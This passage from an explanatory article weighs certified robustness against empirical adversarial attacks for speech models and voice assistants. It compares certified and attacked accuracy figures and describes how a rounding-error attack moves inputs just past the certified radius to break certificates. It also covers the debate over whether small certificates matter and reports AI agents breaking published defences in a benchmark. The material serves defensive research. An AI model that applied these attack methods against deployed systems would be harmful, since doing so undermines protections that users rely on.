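The attack failed to force its response in 100 − 8.3 = 91.7% of trials with the defended model. (By coincidence, this is also the attack's success rate without the defence.) Using 47.0% as C and 91.7% as A does not establish that the true robustness lies between them, because none of the conditions for that conclusion clearly holds.

| | The 47.0% | The 91.7% |
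|---|---|---|
| System | Vote over 1,000 noisy runs | One run without noise |
| Recordings | Not specified | 1,000 held-out recordings |
| Perturbations | Changes to the vectors up to radius 0.5 | Sounds up to the masking threshold |
| Error | A different type of response, out of nine | The response the attacker chose |

The deployed version has no certificate, and Shamsaie and Modarressi report no attacks on the smoothed version. A single run can be wrong about a recording even when the vote on it is stable, so 47.0% isn't a lower limit for the deployed version.

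The perturbations differ even more in size. The certificate's limit is 26 dB below the masking threshold, so a sound at the threshold has about 20 times the certified amplitude. Even the weakest attack budget, −20 dB, is twice the certificate's limit. At the present noise level, doubling the certified radius would take more than 15 million noisy runs per recording, all with the same answer. Doubling the noise would also double the radius, but only if the model's answers stayed consistent. To reach the masking threshold with 1,000 runs, the defender would need noise 20 times as strong, which would probably leave little of the speech in the vectors.

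The two definitions of error overlap, but neither includes the other. An attack that makes the model produce nonsense instead of the chosen response fails by the attacker's standard, but the user still gets a useless answer. The share of correct responses under attack could therefore be well below 91.7%. Conversely, an attack that forces a response of the same type as the original would succeed by the attacker's standard without contradicting a certificate.

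Someone could run a matching test by attacking the smoothed version on the same recordings used for certification, limiting the changes to the certified radius and counting every change in the type of response. Accuracy could then not fall below 47.0%, apart from a small allowance for false certificates.

Shamsaie and Modarressi also compare the 47.0% with 31.5% for a defence that adds noise to the waveform. Comparing the two percentages doesn't show which defence is better because, as Park and colleagues warn, certificates for features aren't comparable with certificates for waveforms.

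### What would refute each claim, and what it costs to make

| Evidence | What it supports | What would refute it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good average in random noise | Similar performance in similar conditions | A clearly worse average on new samples from those conditions | Collecting recordings that represent actual use |
| Successful attack | The worst case is at least this bad | Failure to reproduce it on the same system and recordings | Skilled work and computing |
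| Failed attack | The system withstood this attack with these settings | For any broader claim, one stronger attack | The same, repeated as attacks improve |
| Certificate | No perturbation in the set changes this answer | A perturbation in the set that does, or an error in the proof or program | Many runs per recording, or a specially built network |

Attacks have refuted certificates, usually by exposing a flaw in the program. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited the way computers round numbers. They found the direction in which the smallest change would alter the answer, moved the input that way by almost exactly the certified radius, and then tried tiny variations around that point. A valid certificate rules out any change of answer within its radius, but when ordinary software measured the perturbation, the attack changed the answer for more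 than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the inputs to a neural network.

These violations can be as small as the thirteenth decimal place, so they don't make a system much easier to attack in practice. But they show that a correct theorem doesn't guarantee a correct program. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and a lower limit for every number and keeps the safe one. Subtracting a little from every radius isn't reliable, because the rounding error can grow with the size of the input and the network.

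Certificates require extra computation mainly after release. A product whose evidence of robustness is a failed attack runs at normal speed, while a smoothed product has to process every new recording many times. In November 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposed a check that needs less computation but gives up the guarantee for individual inputs. The check could simply approve an answer when the network's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. The defender sets that threshold on a sample of ordinary inputs so that, on average over future inputs, an attacker can get a changed answer approved at most 5% of the time.

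On ImageNet photographs, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of inputs at a small radius and ran the network 2,000 times for each. The faster check accepted 56.1% with 51 runs, 50 of which only chose the answer. Using full smoothing on the inputs that the check rejected raised the total to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per input. The 5% failure rate is an average, so the failures could all fall on one group of inputs, which for a voice assistant might be a single accent or the word "stop".

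### Are small certificates worth having?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". Many certificates cover too small a range of changes to rule out imperceptible attacks, and the word "guarantee" can lead a company to drop other protections. They also point out that an attacked input can be certified. If an attacker pushes a recording far enough into the region of a wrong answer, that answer becomes stable and the system certifies it, so a certificate doesn't indicate that a recording is genuine.

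Mangal and colleagues defend certificates as the way out of a cycle in which each new defence lasts until somebody finds a better attack. Accuracy under attack depends on which attacks existed at the time of the test, whereas Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet has needed no revision for attacks invented since 2019. Mangal and colleagues also propose that systems answer only when they can certify the input they received. If an attacker stayed within the certified radius, the answer is the same as it would have been for the original input.

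That proposal and the warning about attacked inputs are both correct. They differ over whether attackers stay within the certified radius, and attackers of speech systems clearly do not. Korzh and colleagues' certificates for speaker recognition ended at a radius of about 0.004 for three-second clips. At 16,000 samples per second, changing every sample by the smallest step a 16-bit file can store gives a norm of about 0.0067, which is outside that radius. An attacker who limits the peak of a perturbation, as many universal attacks do, has no reason to keep it that faint.

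Cullen and colleagues also warn that radii can help attackers by showing how large a change they need to make. A company can reduce that risk by keeping the radii private. But certificates end the cycle only for the changes they cover, and the company can't so easily stop an attacker from making a different kind of change, such as resynthesizing the speech as Liao and colleagues did.

Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small perturbations is a minimum requirement, and that nobody can define "sounds the same" precisely enough to certify it. The difficulty is greater for systems that talk. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also shortened to *Position*, point out that principled defences need a bounded set of attacks and a clear definition of failure, which language models usually lack. Shamsaie and Modarressi got around this by sorting responses into nine types,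 so their certificate guarantees only that the judge would assign the same type.

For the speech systems tested so far, Cullen and colleagues have the stronger case. No published audio certificate covers the attacks that worry users, and a company choosing a voice assistant today would learn more from a strong adaptive attack. Cullen and colleagues concede that a small guarantee is still an improvement, and it does little harm to security if nobody relaxes other precautions because of it. But larger certificates would be very valuable, because attack tests go out of date faster as attacks become easier to develop. In 2025, a group of AI agents broke 37% of the real defences in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of published defences against adversarial perturbations. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so a defence that has survived only human attackers may soon face many more attempts.
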